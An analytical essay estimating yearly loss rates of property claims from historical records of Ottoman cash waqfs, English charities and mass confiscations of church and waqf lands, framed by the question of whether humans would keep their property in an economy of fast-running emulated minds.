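# How long property claims, trusts and endowments have survived, and what that suggests for human property among fast-running minds

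## What counts as the survival of a property claim

A property claim is a legally recognised right to an asset or to payments from it, such as a land title, an endowment or a bond. Many legal systems let such claims run for ever, and archives record how long some of them lasted. If minds that run far faster than people come to do most of the work, would human owners keep what they own? Can the archives be used to estimate a yearly rate of loss? The economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy of fast minds, run by emulated human brains, in *The Age of Em* (2016). His colleague Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that a small risk of expropriation in each generation of emulations would add up to a large risk in each human year. Guive's *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, argues that AIs that own property would have reason to let human rentiers (people who live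 on income from property) keep theirs.

### Five kinds of claim

In England and Wales, only the Crown owns land outright. According to the *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002), everyone else holds an estate in it, either freehold, which has no end date, or leasehold, which runs for a fixed term. The holder manages the land and takes what it yields. Buyers used to read the old deeds, make searches and inspect the land to find out whether the seller had power to sell. Registered land has a single statement of title, which the state guarantees, and anyone who loses by a mistake in it can claim an indemnity. HM Land Registry's *Recovering indemnity payments* (2017) puts the bill for 2015/16 at £8 million on 1,003 claims, and lists forged deeds as the most expensive kind of mistake in recent years. An owner may therefore lose a plot but keep its value in money, so whether the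 claim counts as surviving depends on whether we track titles or wealth.

In a trust, a founder, called the settlor, puts assets under the control of a trustee for a beneficiary or a stated purpose. HCCH's *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026), a guide to the international convention on trusts, lists three features: the assets form a fund separate from the trustee's own estate, the title is in the name of the trustee or someone acting for the trustee, and the trustee must account for the assets. English lawyers developed the trust from about the 12th century, for knights away at war and for friars whose vows barred them from owning anything. The common law let a titleholder do anything lawful with the property, so a cheated beneficiary had to petition the monarch, and later the Lord Chancellor. Those petitions grew into equity, a set of remedies that courts still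 apply and that gives the beneficiary an ownership interest of his own. If the trustee sells a house, that interest carries over to the proceeds, so the sale of a trust's land should not be counted as the end of the trust.

The waqf is an endowment under Islamic law and is older than the English trust. Its legal form took shape from about 755, according to Kuran (2001), *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*. A founder permanently set aside income-producing property to pay for a stated service, such as a soup kitchen, a school or a neighbourhood's taxes. A manager, the mutawalli, had in principle to follow the founder's deed to the letter, and a judge supervised. Kuran argues that many founders cared more about protecting their wealth than about earning religious merit. Rulers regularly confiscated ordinary property but hesitated to seize a waqf because it was considered sacred,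 and founders could appoint themselves manager and draw a good salary. *The Role of Legal Doctrine in the Decline of the Islamic Waqf* (Schoenblum 1999) notes that a waqf had to be permanent to be valid, so dedicating a house to the poor for twenty years did not create one.

It is harder to say who owns a waqf. According to Schoenblum, the classical doctrine is that the property passes to God. HCCH reports that modern laws differ, with Egypt leaving ownership with the founder, Jordan leaving it with nobody, and Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates treating the waqf as a legal entity in itself. Today the manager is almost always a government ministry or directorate.

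Some founders endowed money instead of land. *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* (Cizakca 2010) describes a case from the court registers of Bursa, in north-western Turkey. In 1676 a man named Mehmed Ali gave 50 grus for a manager to lend out at ten to eleven per cent a year, with the return paying for an annual banquet for the poor. He then demanded the money back, the manager refused, and a judge declared the gift irrevocable. Founders went through this lawsuit as a standard procedure, because jurists had disagreed over whether a founder could revoke his gift and a ruling settled the question.

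English church endowments raised a similar legal problem. *The Corporation Sole* (Maitland 1900) traces it to the 12th century, when church law was gradually taking parish churches away from their patrons. Until then, a patron had in effect owned the building, its tithes and the glebe (the land that supported the priest). The patron kept the right to choose the priest, which the king's courts protected, and the priest held the land for himself and his successors. But the post stood empty for a while after a priest died, and even in the 17th century the jurist Edward Coke wrote that the ownership of the glebe was "a question in our books". Coke's answer was the corporation sole, a legal person made up of one officeholder at a time.

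Monasteries fitted into the law more easily because, as Catholic Answers explains, it regarded a religious community as a body in which nobody ever dies. Land that came to such a body tended to stay there. Lawyers called this mortmain, the "dead hand", which the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Mortmain* defines as a form of possession by a corporation that makes land inalienable. Founders needed the king's licence for it, but a licence was not always enough. Edward III and Richard II had both confirmed Romayn's Chantry, an endowment for a priest to sing masses. According to Maitland, it still needed a private Act of Parliament in 1454, because a new generation of lawyers no longer accepted the documents that had satisfied the old one.

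A perpetual bond pays interest with no date for repaying the principal. The bondholder owns the claim and receives the interest, while the borrower has to find the money each year. When the borrower is a government, the courts that might compel payment are its own, so the holder depends largely on the government's wish to borrow again and on any institution that can make it keep its promise. Kuran observes that Middle Eastern sultans could not borrow enough from their subjects, who had no reason to believe they would be repaid, while English kings found lenders far more willing in the 17th century as Parliament grew more powerful. The *'perpetuities' directory*, an online collection of readings on long-lived institutions, lists an article on a Dutch water bond, now held by Yale University, that still paid interest after 367 years.

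### Four meanings of survival

Historians who write that an endowment "survived" may have any of four facts in mind:

1. The legal title stands. A court or a registry would still recognise the claim.
2. The same holder has it, or a successor in the line that the founder or the law laid down.
3. It keeps its real value, so that the income buys about as much as it did at the start.
4. It still serves its purpose. Where the fund lives on but pays for something its founder did not intend, the change is purpose drift.

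An invented endowment shows how parts of a property claim can end at widely different times. In 1600 a merchant endows ten shops worth 1,000 silver coins. The rent of 100 coins a year buys bread for the poor of the district, and the merchant's eldest living descendant is to manage the endowment. In 1680 the family dies out and a judge appoints a stranger as manager. In 1720 a fire destroys the shops. The manager has no money to rebuild, so he grants a builder a very long lease for 1,000 coins up front, which pay for the rebuilding, and 10 coins a year after that. In 1830 a ministry takes over the management and gives the 10 coins to a school. In 1920 a new law lets tenants buy out such titles for a fee, and the tenant does so.

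The founder's line of managers lasted 80 years, and the income kept its value for 120. The poor received bread for 230 years, though very little by the end, and the legal title lasted 320.

Cizakca describes real leases of this sort, called "double rent" leases, which Ottoman state law adopted in 1611–12 after a series of fires in Istanbul. The tenant paid a lump sum roughly equal to the value of the property, then a yearly rent of between 1/112 and 1/30 of that sum, for up to ninety years. In practice, the waqf and the tenant both came to own the property. Reforms in 1833 and 1867 let tenants bequeath their leases, and the law of the Turkish Republic later let them become full owners for a payment. A count of titles alone would have shown these waqfs as intact until close to the end.

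A purpose can also outlast whoever it was meant to benefit. Kuran reports that half a century after Turkey abolished its monarchy, congregations at some Anatolian mosques still closed their services with a prayer for the reigning sultan's health, because the founding deeds required it. In a family waqf, the fund may keep its full value while each beneficiary's part shrinks, a problem Schoenblum raises. If every descendant has three children, one share becomes 243 after five generations.

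A lost property claim can also be restored. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II seized scores of waqfs in the 1470s to pay for his army and public works, and his son Bayezid II gave the lands back a few years later. A historian with records from the 1470s alone would report that these endowments had ended.

Some endings should not count as losses. A leaseholder whose lease runs its full term has received what was agreed, and an owner who sells at a fair price has exchanged one asset for another. Expropriation is a narrower category, in which a state or other power takes property without full payment.

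A claim's real value should be measured by its share of total wealth as well as by what it can buy. Suppose an endowment buys the same quantity of bread for two centuries while the economy around it grows tenfold. Its beneficiaries eat as well as before, but their share of total wealth has fallen by nine tenths. This dilution does not appear in a register of titles.

### The yearly rate of loss

Survival over different spans becomes comparable once it is a yearly rate. Let r be the chance that a claim still alive at the start of a year is lost during it, and assume that r never changes. Out of a large number of claims, the share S that survives t years is then

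S = exp(−rt)

If a constant fraction r of claims disappears each year, the share S that survives t years is (1 − r)^t, which is close to e^(−rt) when r is small. Solving the approximation for r gives the rate of loss from the share that survived, r = −ln(S)/t. The half-life, the time in which half the claims disappear, is ln(2)/r, or about 0.693/r.

If claims are lost at 1% a year, their half-life is 69 years. About 37% are left after 100 years and 0.7% after 500. The loss rate r can also be estimated from records. If 60 of 100 endowments in an archive survived for 50 years, then r = −ln(0.6)/50, or about 1% a year. The same calculation applies to erosion, so inflation of 3% a year halves the buying power of a fixed payment in 23 years.

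The choice of meaning matters a great deal here. Suppose that the dates in the merchant's story were the half-lives of a large population of such endowments:

| What survives | Half-life (years) | Yearly rate of loss | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's line of managers | 80 | 0.87% | 1 in 5,800 |
| Real value of the income | 120 | 0.58% | 1 in 320 |
| Original purpose | 230 | 0.30% | 1 in 20 |
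| Legal title | 320 | 0.22% | 1 in 9 |

The yearly rates differ by a factor of four, and the odds over a millennium by a factor of more than 600.

Survival over long spans can also reveal little about the annual failure rate. A commenter in the forum thread *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101* objected to Hanson's scenario on the grounds that, as far as the commenter knew, no waqf founded around the year 1000 still exists. Even if that is true, the failure rate could have been low or high. At only 0.5% a year, a hundred endowments would leave fewer than one survivor on average after a thousand years, and at 2% or 5% they would almost certainly leave none. These figures also assume a constant rate, which is a simplification. New endowments may fail more often than old ones, and a single decree may end thousands on the same day (correlated loss), which the formula would treat as thousands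 of independent failures.

With fast minds, how long a claim survives also depends on whether we count calendar years or subjective years. Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed to be typical of his emulations. A mind at that speed experiences a thousand years in one calendar year, so each subjective year lasts about 8.8 calendar hours. Caplan's objection has force only to the extent that risks to property accumulate with subjective years rather than calendar years.

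### What the records observe

Five kinds of evidence bear on these rates, and they observe different things.

Registers list endowments at intervals, so a historian can trace one from list to list. The Bursa registers are unusually detailed. According to Cizakca, a typical 18th-century entry gives the waqf's name, purpose, district and manager, its original capital and later additions, the year's return and how the manager spent it, and the names of borrowers. Combined with a price series, such an entry provides evidence on all four meanings of survival. But the registers are incomplete. Clerks often left out the district, which Cizakca needed to tell one waqf from another, and some waqfs that seemed to have vanished reappeared in later volumes.

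Records of seizure, such as decrees and inventories, give the date a title ended and the number of others that ended with it. They are poor evidence about endowments that had already declined, or that a later ruler restored. Family and land records (deeds, wills, surveys, tax rolls) track who held the property. They can show that a field left a family's hands, but often not whether the family sold it willingly. Payment records show whether a government paid its interest, in what currency, and how large a haircut (the share of the debt's value that creditors lose) it imposed when it could not or would not pay in full.

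Case histories give the most detail and are often the only source that reveals purpose drift. But people tend to write the history of a college or a trust because it still exists, so judging from such cases introduces survivorship bias. *Decline of the Ottoman Cash Waqfs* makes this point about the great foundations of the sultans, some of which still operate after centuries. It argues that the relevant figure is the average survival of all waqfs, which nobody had yet calculated in any locality for those that held real estate.

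## Registers that follow endowments over time

The best evidence on how long the average endowment lasted comes from places where officials listed a town's endowments more than once. Officials in the Ottoman city of Bursa did so for more than two and a half centuries, and Cizakca used their registers to revisit a dispute among 16th-century jurists over endowments of money. Everyone agreed that a waqf, or Islamic endowment, had to be permanent. Civizade, the military judge of the empire's European provinces, challenged the endowment of money, and his side expected such funds to collapse fairly soon. Abussuud Efendi, the empire's chief jurist, replied that they were as likely to last as endowments of land and buildings. The two sides argued for more than a century without settling the question.

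### The cash waqfs of Bursa

The historians Barkan and Ayverdi had already compared three registers of Istanbul waqfs, but these covered only 76 years. Clerks may also have filled more than one register in a year, so a waqf that seems to have vanished may have been recorded in a volume that is now missing. Cizakca covered a longer period and followed each waqf individually. He identified about seventy volumes in the Bursa court archive, chose a set roughly 20 years apart between 1555 and 1823, and entered 2,688 records into a computer. The computer sorted them by district and then by date, so he could look for the same waqf in successive registers.

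He ended up with 761 individual waqfs. He called a waqf perpetual if it lasted at least 100 years, and 148 of the 761 did, or 19%. At a constant rate of loss, that means

r = −ln(148/761)/100 ≈ 1.6% a year

and a half-life of about 42 years. The registers he used end in 1823, before a government ministry took charge of the cash waqfs, so the rate probably reflects funds that failed one at a time.

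Survival here means only that the fund still existed. The registers also list what each waqf spent its income on, and IslamicMarkets' *Cash Waqfs*, a summary of the study, gives totals for the whole city. Food for the poor took 0.7% of all spending in 1667 and 20% in 1823. Managers of old funds may have changed what they paid for, or new founders may have had different wishes, so the city totals don't show whether existing funds drifted from their original purposes.

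### How gaps in the registers affect the rate

Some gaps in the registers make the waqfs look shorter-lived than they were. Cizakca could not match an entry to a waqf when the clerk left out the district, so 148 is a minimum. He expected the true share to be just over 20%, which hardly changes the rate. The dates of the registers also understate how long waqfs lasted. A waqf that first appears in 1693 and last appears in 1785 has a recorded life of 92 years, though it may have lasted 110.

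Waqfs founded late affect the estimate much more. A waqf founded after 1723 could not reach its hundredth year by 1823, but it still counts among the 761 if it appears in the registers. Cizakca reports average returns for ten years, six of them after 1723, so there may be many such waqfs. If they made up half of the 761, then 148 of the about 380 waqfs that could have lasted a century did so. The loss rate would fall to 0.9% a year and the half-life would rise to 73 years.

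Other waqfs closed too soon to appear in any register. At a loss rate of 1.6% a year, about 15% of the waqfs founded between two registers 20 years apart would close before the second. Missing them doesn't bias the estimate if the loss rate is constant, because a waqf already on the list then has the same chance of lasting another century as a new one. But if new waqfs failed faster than old ones, as seems likely, 1.6% describes established waqfs and is too low for new ones.

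It is also unclear which waqfs the 761 include. Cizakca describes them as waqfs that he "repeatedly identified across several different years". He may mean that there were 761 distinct waqfs in all and that the other entries are repeat appearances, or he may have left out every waqf that he found only once. If he left those out, the 761 account for at least 1,522 of the 2,688 entries, because each appears at least twice, and there could be up to 1,166 more waqfs with a single entry each. The share that lasted a century could then be as low as 148 in 1,927.

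| Assumption | Share lasting 100 years | Yearly rate of loss | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the 761 came too late to reach 100 | 39% | 0.9% | 73 |
| Figures as published | 19% | 1.6% | 42 |
| The 761 leave out as many single appearances as possible | 8% | 2.6% | 27 |

A rough check favours the first reading. If registers are 20 years apart and the loss rate is 1.6% a year, a waqf has a 72% chance of surviving from one register to the next and would appear in 3.6 registers on average. The actual average is 3.5 (2,688/761). If Cizakca had dropped the waqfs that appear only once, the average for the rest should be about one higher. The match may be partly luck, since the registers were not evenly spaced and the series ends in 1823, but it makes 2.6% look too high.

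All three rates are well below that of listed companies, which have a half-life of roughly 10.5 years, or a loss of 6.6% a year. But companies often leave the stock exchange because another firm buys them and pays their shareholders. Those shareholders may have lost nothing, so 6.6% overstates the risk to owners' property.

### How endowments ended without seizure

A typical register entry had no place to record why a waqf ended, so historians have to infer the causes from how the funds worked.

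In the most common kind of loan, the borrower handed over his house to the waqf as security. He went on living there and paid rent, which was effectively interest, until he repaid the loan and the house became fully his again. According to Cizakca, a waqf lent to ten or twelve people in an average year, so one bad debt would rarely have ruined it.

The accounts of a waqf in Bursa's Orhan Gazi district for 1785 show how a fund could grow. It began with 2,377.5 grus, and the manager added the previous year's profit and three gifts from other waqfs, bringing it to 2,729. He lent this to 20 people and earned 257.5 grus, or 9.4%. The waqf spent 86.5 grus on the neighbourhood's taxes, religious recitals, candles, wages and other expenses. The remaining 171 grus went back into the capital, increasing it by 6%.

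Cizakca thinks that additions of this kind explain why some waqfs lasted. In a sample of 36 of the 148 waqfs that lasted more than a century, he found that 29 had added to their original capital. This evidence is weaker than it looks because he does not give the figure for waqfs that failed. Survival may also have led to the additions, since a fund that lasts 150 years has more chances to receive a gift than one that closes after 15.

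Cizakca often found transfers between waqfs and had no satisfactory explanation for them. Some may have been small waqfs ending by passing all their capital to larger ones. The registers would then show a loss even though the money had survived under another name.

Many waqf founders wrote the lending rate into the deed, and managers could not lawfully raise it later. Cizakca calculated returns for 1,563 entries between 1667 and 1805, and all but four lay between 9 and 12%. French merchants in Istanbul reported market rates of 25% in 1672 and 1686 and 20% in 1698. The waqfs were lending at about half the market rate or less, so anyone who could borrow from them and lend at the market rate could make a good profit.

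Managers were well placed to borrow from the waqfs they ran. In the Timurtas district, Halil Efendi ran seven waqfs in 1767 and borrowed 14 grus from two of them. His successor, Ahmet Efendi, ran six in 1785 and had borrowed 79 grus from four of them, more than his salary of 50.5 grus. Cizakca found that managers became more important as borrowers between 1749 and 1823. He argues that they passed the money on to moneychangers. According to two French merchants' deputies, moneychangers borrowed at 12 to 13% and lent at about 20%.

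The dates do not fit this argument very well. The registers name borrowers only from 1749, and by 1748 the rate in Istanbul had already fallen to 10%, slightly below what Bursa's waqfs charged. Cizakca notes that the gap between the two cities' rates narrowed and suggests that the managers' own lending may have caused this. He also estimates that about fifty people borrowed from more than one waqf in 1767, and that most of them were probably managers, but he extrapolated the number from a single man, Ali Molla. There is good evidence that managers borrowed from their own funds, but much weaker evidence that this ruined many of them.

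The damage from fixed rates was more visible in the waqfs' share of the credit market. *Decline of the Ottoman Cash Waqfs* puts their total capital at 90.75 million grus in 1908. At about the same time, the Ziraat Bank, an agricultural bank about 20 years old, was lending 563 million. The bank drew on the public's savings, while each waqf normally began with one founder's money. A count of surviving waqfs would not show this dilution of their share.

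Waqfs that held real estate faced other dangers. Fires and earthquakes destroyed their buildings, and their farmland lost its fertility. Artisans who rented shops from a waqf refused rent increases, and state support made them hard to evict, so a waqf could grow poorer without losing any of its shops.

The "double rent" lease began as a remedy for disasters, but waqfs slowly lost property through it. Islamic law traditionally forbade long leases of waqf property, though some 10th-century jurists had approved a workaround in which the manager signed a series of leases at one sitting. For a double-rent lease, a judge also had to agree that the waqf was in dire need. The tenant paid a lump sum and then a yearly rent of at most 3.3% of it, while Bursa's cash waqfs earned nearly 11% on their money, so most of the property's value passed to the tenant on the day he signed.

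Over such long leases, people also lost track of who owned what. Cizakca thinks some tenants must eventually have taken over the property, and reports that in Egypt the practice produced something close to private ownership. He could not quantify these losses.

He also could not say whether Abussuud Efendi was right that money lasted as well as land, because he had no survival rate for real-estate waqfs to compare with the one from Bursa. Given the fires and the leases, he warned against assuming that buildings lasted better.

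Newer work on Ottoman endowments has concentrated on how they began. Özvar and Yıldırım (2022), in *Long-Term Changes in the Creation of New Cash Waqfs in Istanbul*, found that the mix of social groups among founders changed considerably over time. Altay (2024), in *Cash Waqf Formation in Sarajevo, 1526-1921*, examined new endowments in that city. Altay and Bulut (2024), in *A Temporal and Gender-Based Analysis on the Ottoman Cash Waqfs*, built a dataset from founding deeds across Ottoman south-eastern Europe to follow changes in the funds' capital between 1506 and 1921. Deeds record when an endowment started and how much capital it had. To find out when it ended, researchers have to look for the same fund in later accounts, as Cizakca did.

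### English charities

In *The Charities of Rural England, 1480-1660*, Jordan (1961) describes his attempt, centuries later, to record every charitable gift and bequest made in ten English counties over those 180 years. The counties held about a third of England's people and at least half of its wealth.

Jordan's chapter on Kent, *General comments on the data*, also describes what became of the money. In Kent, 6,662 donors gave about £252,000, 81% of it as capital meant to produce income forever. Of the 436 resulting trusts whose later history Jordan knew, only 38 had disappeared, more often by merging with another fund than by outright loss. Those 38 had held 2.9% of the founding capital of all 436.

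Most of the trusts date from after 1600, and about half of Jordan's latest valuations date from the 1860s. If we take 250 years as a typical span, the rate of loss is −ln(398/436)/250, or about 0.04% a year, which gives a half-life of about 1,900 years. The rate in Bursa was about 45 times as high.

English trustees may well have been more secure than Ottoman ones, but much of this gap probably comes from how Jordan chose his trusts. He picked the 436 because he knew a lot about them, including how later trustees had run them. They held only 41% of the capital that Kent's donors had endowed. In his work on rural England he relied heavily on the reports of 19th-century charity commissioners, which were much more likely to cover a charity that was still running than one that had failed in 1690. Jordan attributes the lost capital to incompetence, illegality and "the slow erosion of time", which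 suggests that his sample did not include the chantries the Crown seized in the 1540s. The 0.04% is best read as the rate for well-documented charities that escaped the Reformation.

Of the 38 trusts that disappeared, only six had started with capital of £100 or more. More than a quarter of all 436 trusts had started with £20 or less. Small charities were hard to rescue, since in the 19th century an application to the Court of Chancery cost about £50 on average and a full lawsuit could take ten years.

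Jordan's figures on value are less encouraging than his count of titles. The capital of the 436 trusts grew almost fourteenfold, from £83,322 to about £1.13 million, and he thought that this had "very possibly" kept pace with prices. Trustees who held land near London did especially well. But at least 130 of the trusts were rent-charges, which paid a fixed sum each year out of someone else's land. If prices rose fourteenfold, a fixed payment had lost 93% of its buying power by the end. Jordan's Buckinghamshire chapter gives the example of an almshouse at Chenies, which the Countess of Warwick founded in 1603 with rent-charges of £50 a year, worth £1,000 at the 5% return that Jordan assumed in Kent. Three centuries later the almshouse still had title to the endowment, but it was worth only £2,270 and had lost most of its real value.

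Some English trustees let land cheaply for long terms, with much the same result as the double-rent leases. John Bedford, a lawyer, left houses and 107 acres to the parish of Aylesbury in the 1490s to mend its roads and help its poor. According to Jordan, the trustees later let the property to friends and relations on long leases at rents far below its worth. Hanley, the county archivist, says some of the trustees tried to use the assets for their own benefit. An Act of Parliament restored the charity in full in 1593.

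Parliament began a national inquiry in 1818, at the urging of the politician Henry Brougham. A year later it widened the inquiry to nearly all charities, except for various schools and colleges, and charities funded by voluntary contributions. In York, according to *Charities* (1961), a chapter in P. M. Tillott's history of the city, the commissioners reported on about 200 charities with a combined income of more than £5,000 a year. In a later Commons debate published by UK Parliament, one speaker noted that the inquiry had run until 1834 and reached its 28th volume, of about 800 folio pages. He thought it had so far produced "little or no return".

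The reports contain much about the charities that still existed, but they do not show what share had been lost. The commissioners could learn of a vanished charity only if a will, a deed or somebody's memory had preserved a trace of it. To get a sound figure, a researcher would need a list of foundations compiled without regard to their later fate, and would then have to search for each one in the reports. Jordan's count of gifts could serve as that list, and his *Philanthropy in England* (1959) discusses the history of trusts in all ten counties. His figure for Kent, 38 losses out of 436, or 9%, cannot be applied to the whole country, because he knew the later history of those trusts before he counted them.

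Losses could also come in clusters. In Kent, 36 donors had made a town government their trustee, and Jordan praised the skill and devotion of these governments over the following centuries. Coventry's corporation did much worse. *The City of Coventry* describes its management as perhaps fairly efficient until the late 17th century. From 1695 it was caught up in long litigation because it had kept the surplus income of Sir Thomas White's Charity, and early in the 18th century it lost control of all its property for seven years. Of the corporation's charities that had completely disappeared by the time Brougham's commissioners visited in 1833, most had disappeared between the 1680s and the 1720s. They had different founders and purposes but shared a trustee, so their losses were correlated.

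## Mass seizures of church, temple and waqf property

Coventry's charities failed together because they shared a trustee. A government can likewise end every endowment in a country with a single decree. However many endowments it ends, the decree counts as only one observation when estimating how often such decrees occur.

### The English monasteries and chantries

England had about 35 monasteries just before the Norman Conquest in 1066. Landowners founded about 600 more over the next century, giving manors in exchange for the monks' prayers, and by 1535 England and Wales had 825. Gifts of land had mostly stopped by 1300, so most of the property had belonged to the monasteries for 240 to 470 years.

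In *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021) studied what happened afterwards in parishes where monasteries had owned land. They first say that monasteries held about a third of all land in England, but later include cathedrals and parish churches in that third. The broader definition is more plausible, because they also report that Church and Crown together held 25–35% in 1436.

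Henry VIII made himself head of the English Church in 1534 and ordered a survey of its income, at first to find out how much he could collect in taxes that had previously gone to the Pope. The *Valor Ecclesiasticus* listed each monastery's manors and what they yielded. Between 1536 and 1540 Parliament passed several Acts that gave all the monasteries' property to the Crown. Monks and nuns generally received pensions, but the prayers that founders had paid for stopped.

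Henry meant to keep the land and live off its income, but he soon began selling it to help pay for an increasingly expensive war with France. Most manors sold for a fixed price of 20 years' income, which gave the buyer a return of 5% a year. No complete list of buyers exists, but according to Heldring and colleagues they often included men who had worked for the monasteries as stewards and rent collectors. The gentry, landowners who ranked below the nobility, held 25% of English land in 1436 and 45–50% in 1688. Over the same period, the share held by Church and Crown fell to 5–10%.

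The Crown seized the chantries next. Founders had turned to them when the mortmain laws made it hard to endow monasteries, so the oldest had held their property for about 250 years. An Act of 1545 let Henry take chantries to help pay for his wars. After his death, the Crown took nearly all the rest under an Act of 1547, on the ground that masses for the dead were superstition. By a traditional count there were 2,374 chantries and free chapels, 90 colleges and 110 hospitals. Founders' legal precautions didn't protect them, because a later Act could override even a private Act of Parliament like the one that rescued Romayn's Chantry in 1454.

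Chantry priests received pensions. Where a priest had also taught a school, the Crown often kept paying a schoolmaster, but inflation soon reduced the value of the fixed salary. Much of the land again went to the gentry, and some town governments and London guilds bought back property they had managed for the chantries.

Earlier closures gave little warning. During the Hundred Years War, kings had dissolved priories that depended on monasteries in France, and in the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey closed some twenty houses to pay for an Oxford college and a school in Ipswich. Wolsey's closures amount to about 0.2% of monasteries a year over the decade. At that rate, about 98% of the houses open in 1530 would have survived to 1540, but none did.

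### The French church lands

On 2 November 1789 the French Constituent Assembly put all Church property at the disposal of the nation. The monarchy was close to bankruptcy, and the deputies hoped to pay its debts by selling land. Estimates of the Church's share range from 6% to 10% of the country, but the share varied widely by place. The Church held a third of the land within Toulouse and only 3% in Limoges. Almost all the French bishoprics existed by 1200, so the Church may have held some of these estates for six centuries or more.

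Local governments began the auctions in December 1790. By the end of 1791 they had sold 40% of the property, and within five years they had sold about 700,000 lots, covering some 6.5% of France. The state gained little. It had issued bonds called assignats, which holders could exchange for confiscated land, but it printed far more than the land could back, and they became almost worthless paper money. Buyers who paid in instalments with assignats got their land very cheaply.

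Historians disagree about who ended up with the Church's land. Speculators bought many lots and soon resold them, and most regional studies conclude that the resales broke up large estates and gave peasants more land. But *The Effects of Land Redistribution* (Finley, Franck and Johnson, 2021) found that landholding became more unequal where the state had auctioned more Church land, and that those areas had larger farms by 1862. The paper's detailed sales data cover only 194 of the 534 districts, though these had about two-thirds of the Church's land.

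The Church lost land it had held for centuries, and in return the Assembly promised to pay the clergy from the state budget. The revolutionary government stopped paying in 1794. Napoleon restored the salaries under an agreement with the Pope in 1801, and they continued until the separation of Church and state in 1905.

### Waqfs from the Ottoman ministry to the Turkish Treasury

At the end of the 18th century the Ottoman Empire had roughly 20,000 waqfs, and Kuran cites an estimate that their combined income equalled a third of the state's revenue. *Keeping while Giving* (Adıgüzel and Kuran, 2024) puts waqf holdings around 1800 at a quarter to a third of all real estate in many parts of the Middle East. A figure of three-quarters of the arable land in Turkey in 1923 is hard to reconcile with that share, but it may include land on which a waqf collected only the taxes.

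In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries, the empire's old standing army, and set up a Ministry of Imperial Waqfs. Waqf income had been falling, partly because of disorganisation and corruption, according to İstanbul Tarihi's *The History of Waqfs and Their Administration*. IslamicMarkets' *Waqf Centralization* reports that the state justified the ministry by pointing to dubious trustees. Historians have commonly seen the ministry as a way to silence the ulema, the religious scholars who lived on waqf income, though Argun disputes this in a doctoral thesis.

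Mahmud seized some land outright. He closed the lodges of the Bektashis, a Sufi order with close ties to the janissaries, and took their endowments. Öyük argues in *Revisiting the 1826 Bektaşi Purge* that this failed to raise the extra money Mahmud wanted for his new army but began a new policy towards waqfs in general.

Most waqfs kept their titles but lost control of their income. An 1863 directive required the managers of cash waqfs to send the treasury any return that the founder had not assigned to a specific service. The 1785 accounts of the Orhan Gazi fund in Bursa show that it added two-thirds of its yearly profit to its capital. Under the 1863 rule, that surplus would have gone to the treasury in Istanbul and the fund would have stopped growing.

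Governments elsewhere took the land itself. Soon after Greece broke away from the Ottoman Empire, its new government expropriated waqf land covering about a third of the country. Waqfs owned half of Algeria's farmland in the mid-19th century and a third of Tunisia's in 1883. Colonial governments in the region took waqf property on a large scale. New city councils could also take waqf property to widen roads. They had to pay compensation, but Kuran notes that well-connected people used these powers for private ends.

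The Turkish Republic went further when it put all schooling under the Ministry of Education and also transferred the buildings and income that waqfs had set aside for schools. IslamicMarkets' *Waqfs During The Turkish Republic* describes a decree that let government offices claim schools attached to mosques without paying compensation. A waqf that wanted to keep collecting rent from such a building had to pay the government the market price.

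The cash waqfs lasted until the 1950s. *Decline of the Ottoman Cash Waqfs* puts their total capital at 322 million grus in 1923 and 11.1 billion in 1943, a rise of 19% a year. Bursa's funds used to earn 9–12% on loans. Lending at those rates could not have produced that growth even if managers had spent nothing, so the 1943 figure probably includes money from other sources, such as sales of buildings.

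In 1954 the state moved all this capital into a new bank, Vakıflar Bankası, in return for shares. According to *Decline of the Ottoman Cash Waqfs*, the General Directorate of Foundations, the government body in charge of waqfs, held 55% of the bank's shares and could not sell them to outsiders. Waqfs that still had their own trustees held another 20%. A 1967 law then forced the remaining waqfs to convert their cash into bank shares, which ended what was left of their separate legal existence.

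In December 2019 the foundations' 58.51% of VakıfBank passed to the Turkish Treasury under a presidential decree, according to the bank's *Share Information General Description*. Daily Sabah's *Majority of VakıfBank transferred to Turkish Treasury* (2019) gives a price of 9.496 lira a share, or about 13.9 billion lira in total. Daily Sabah (2017) reported that an earlier decree required the government to set the price from three valuations and pay with sukuk, a form of Islamic bond.

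A cash waqf that survived all of this would have been a fund of silver coins in 1700, an entry in a ministry's accounts in 1863, a holding of bank shares in 1967 and government debt after 2019. It received something in exchange at two of these steps, so 1954 should not be recorded as a total loss. But the founder's manager and borrowers were gone, and the government set the terms as both the buyer and the seller's guardian.

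Some abolitions took little from the people who had been living on the income. When Syria ended family waqfs in 1949 and Egypt did the same in 1952, the property generally went to the living beneficiaries, so the wealth stayed with the family.

Indian courts had long accepted that land could become a waqf through religious use over many years, without any deed. The Waqf (Amendment) Act 2025 ended this for new claims and protected existing ones only if they were already registered and neither in dispute nor on government land. In September 2025 the Supreme Court declined to suspend the whole Act but blocked several parts of it, including a rule that disputed land would stop counting as waqf while an official decided whether the government owned it. The Act does not itself seize property, and its effect on old endowments depends on how many can produce papers. The Ottomans set a precedent after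 conquering Egypt in 1517, when they required every waqf to document its legitimacy. Kuran reports that officials claimed substantial properties in this way.

### Five other seizures

| Seizure | What was at stake | How long held | Who took it, and compensation | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greco-Roman temple endowments, 4th century | Temple treasure and land across the Roman Empire | Several centuries in many cases | Christian emperors from Constantine on; none | Imperial estates, churches and private owners |
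| Chinese Buddhist monasteries, 845 | By the official count, 4,600 monasteries and 40,000 smaller shrines | Up to about 500 years | Emperor Wuzong; none, and 260,500 monks and nuns had to return to lay life | The state, which melted down bronze statues for coins |
| German church lands, 1803 | Church-ruled territories with about 3 million people, and the estates of monasteries | Up to 1,000 years | Princes who had lost land to France; pensions and a duty to support the churches | The princes' own states |
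| Spanish church lands, from 1836 | Property of monasteries, then of other clergy | Several centuries in many cases | Governments with a civil war and a large debt to pay for; state support for clergy | Buyers at auction, mostly people who already had money |
| Mexican church property, 1856–59 | Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of national wealth | Up to 335 years | Liberal governments; a forced sale that left the Church the proceeds, then seizure without payment | Tenants, merchants and speculators |

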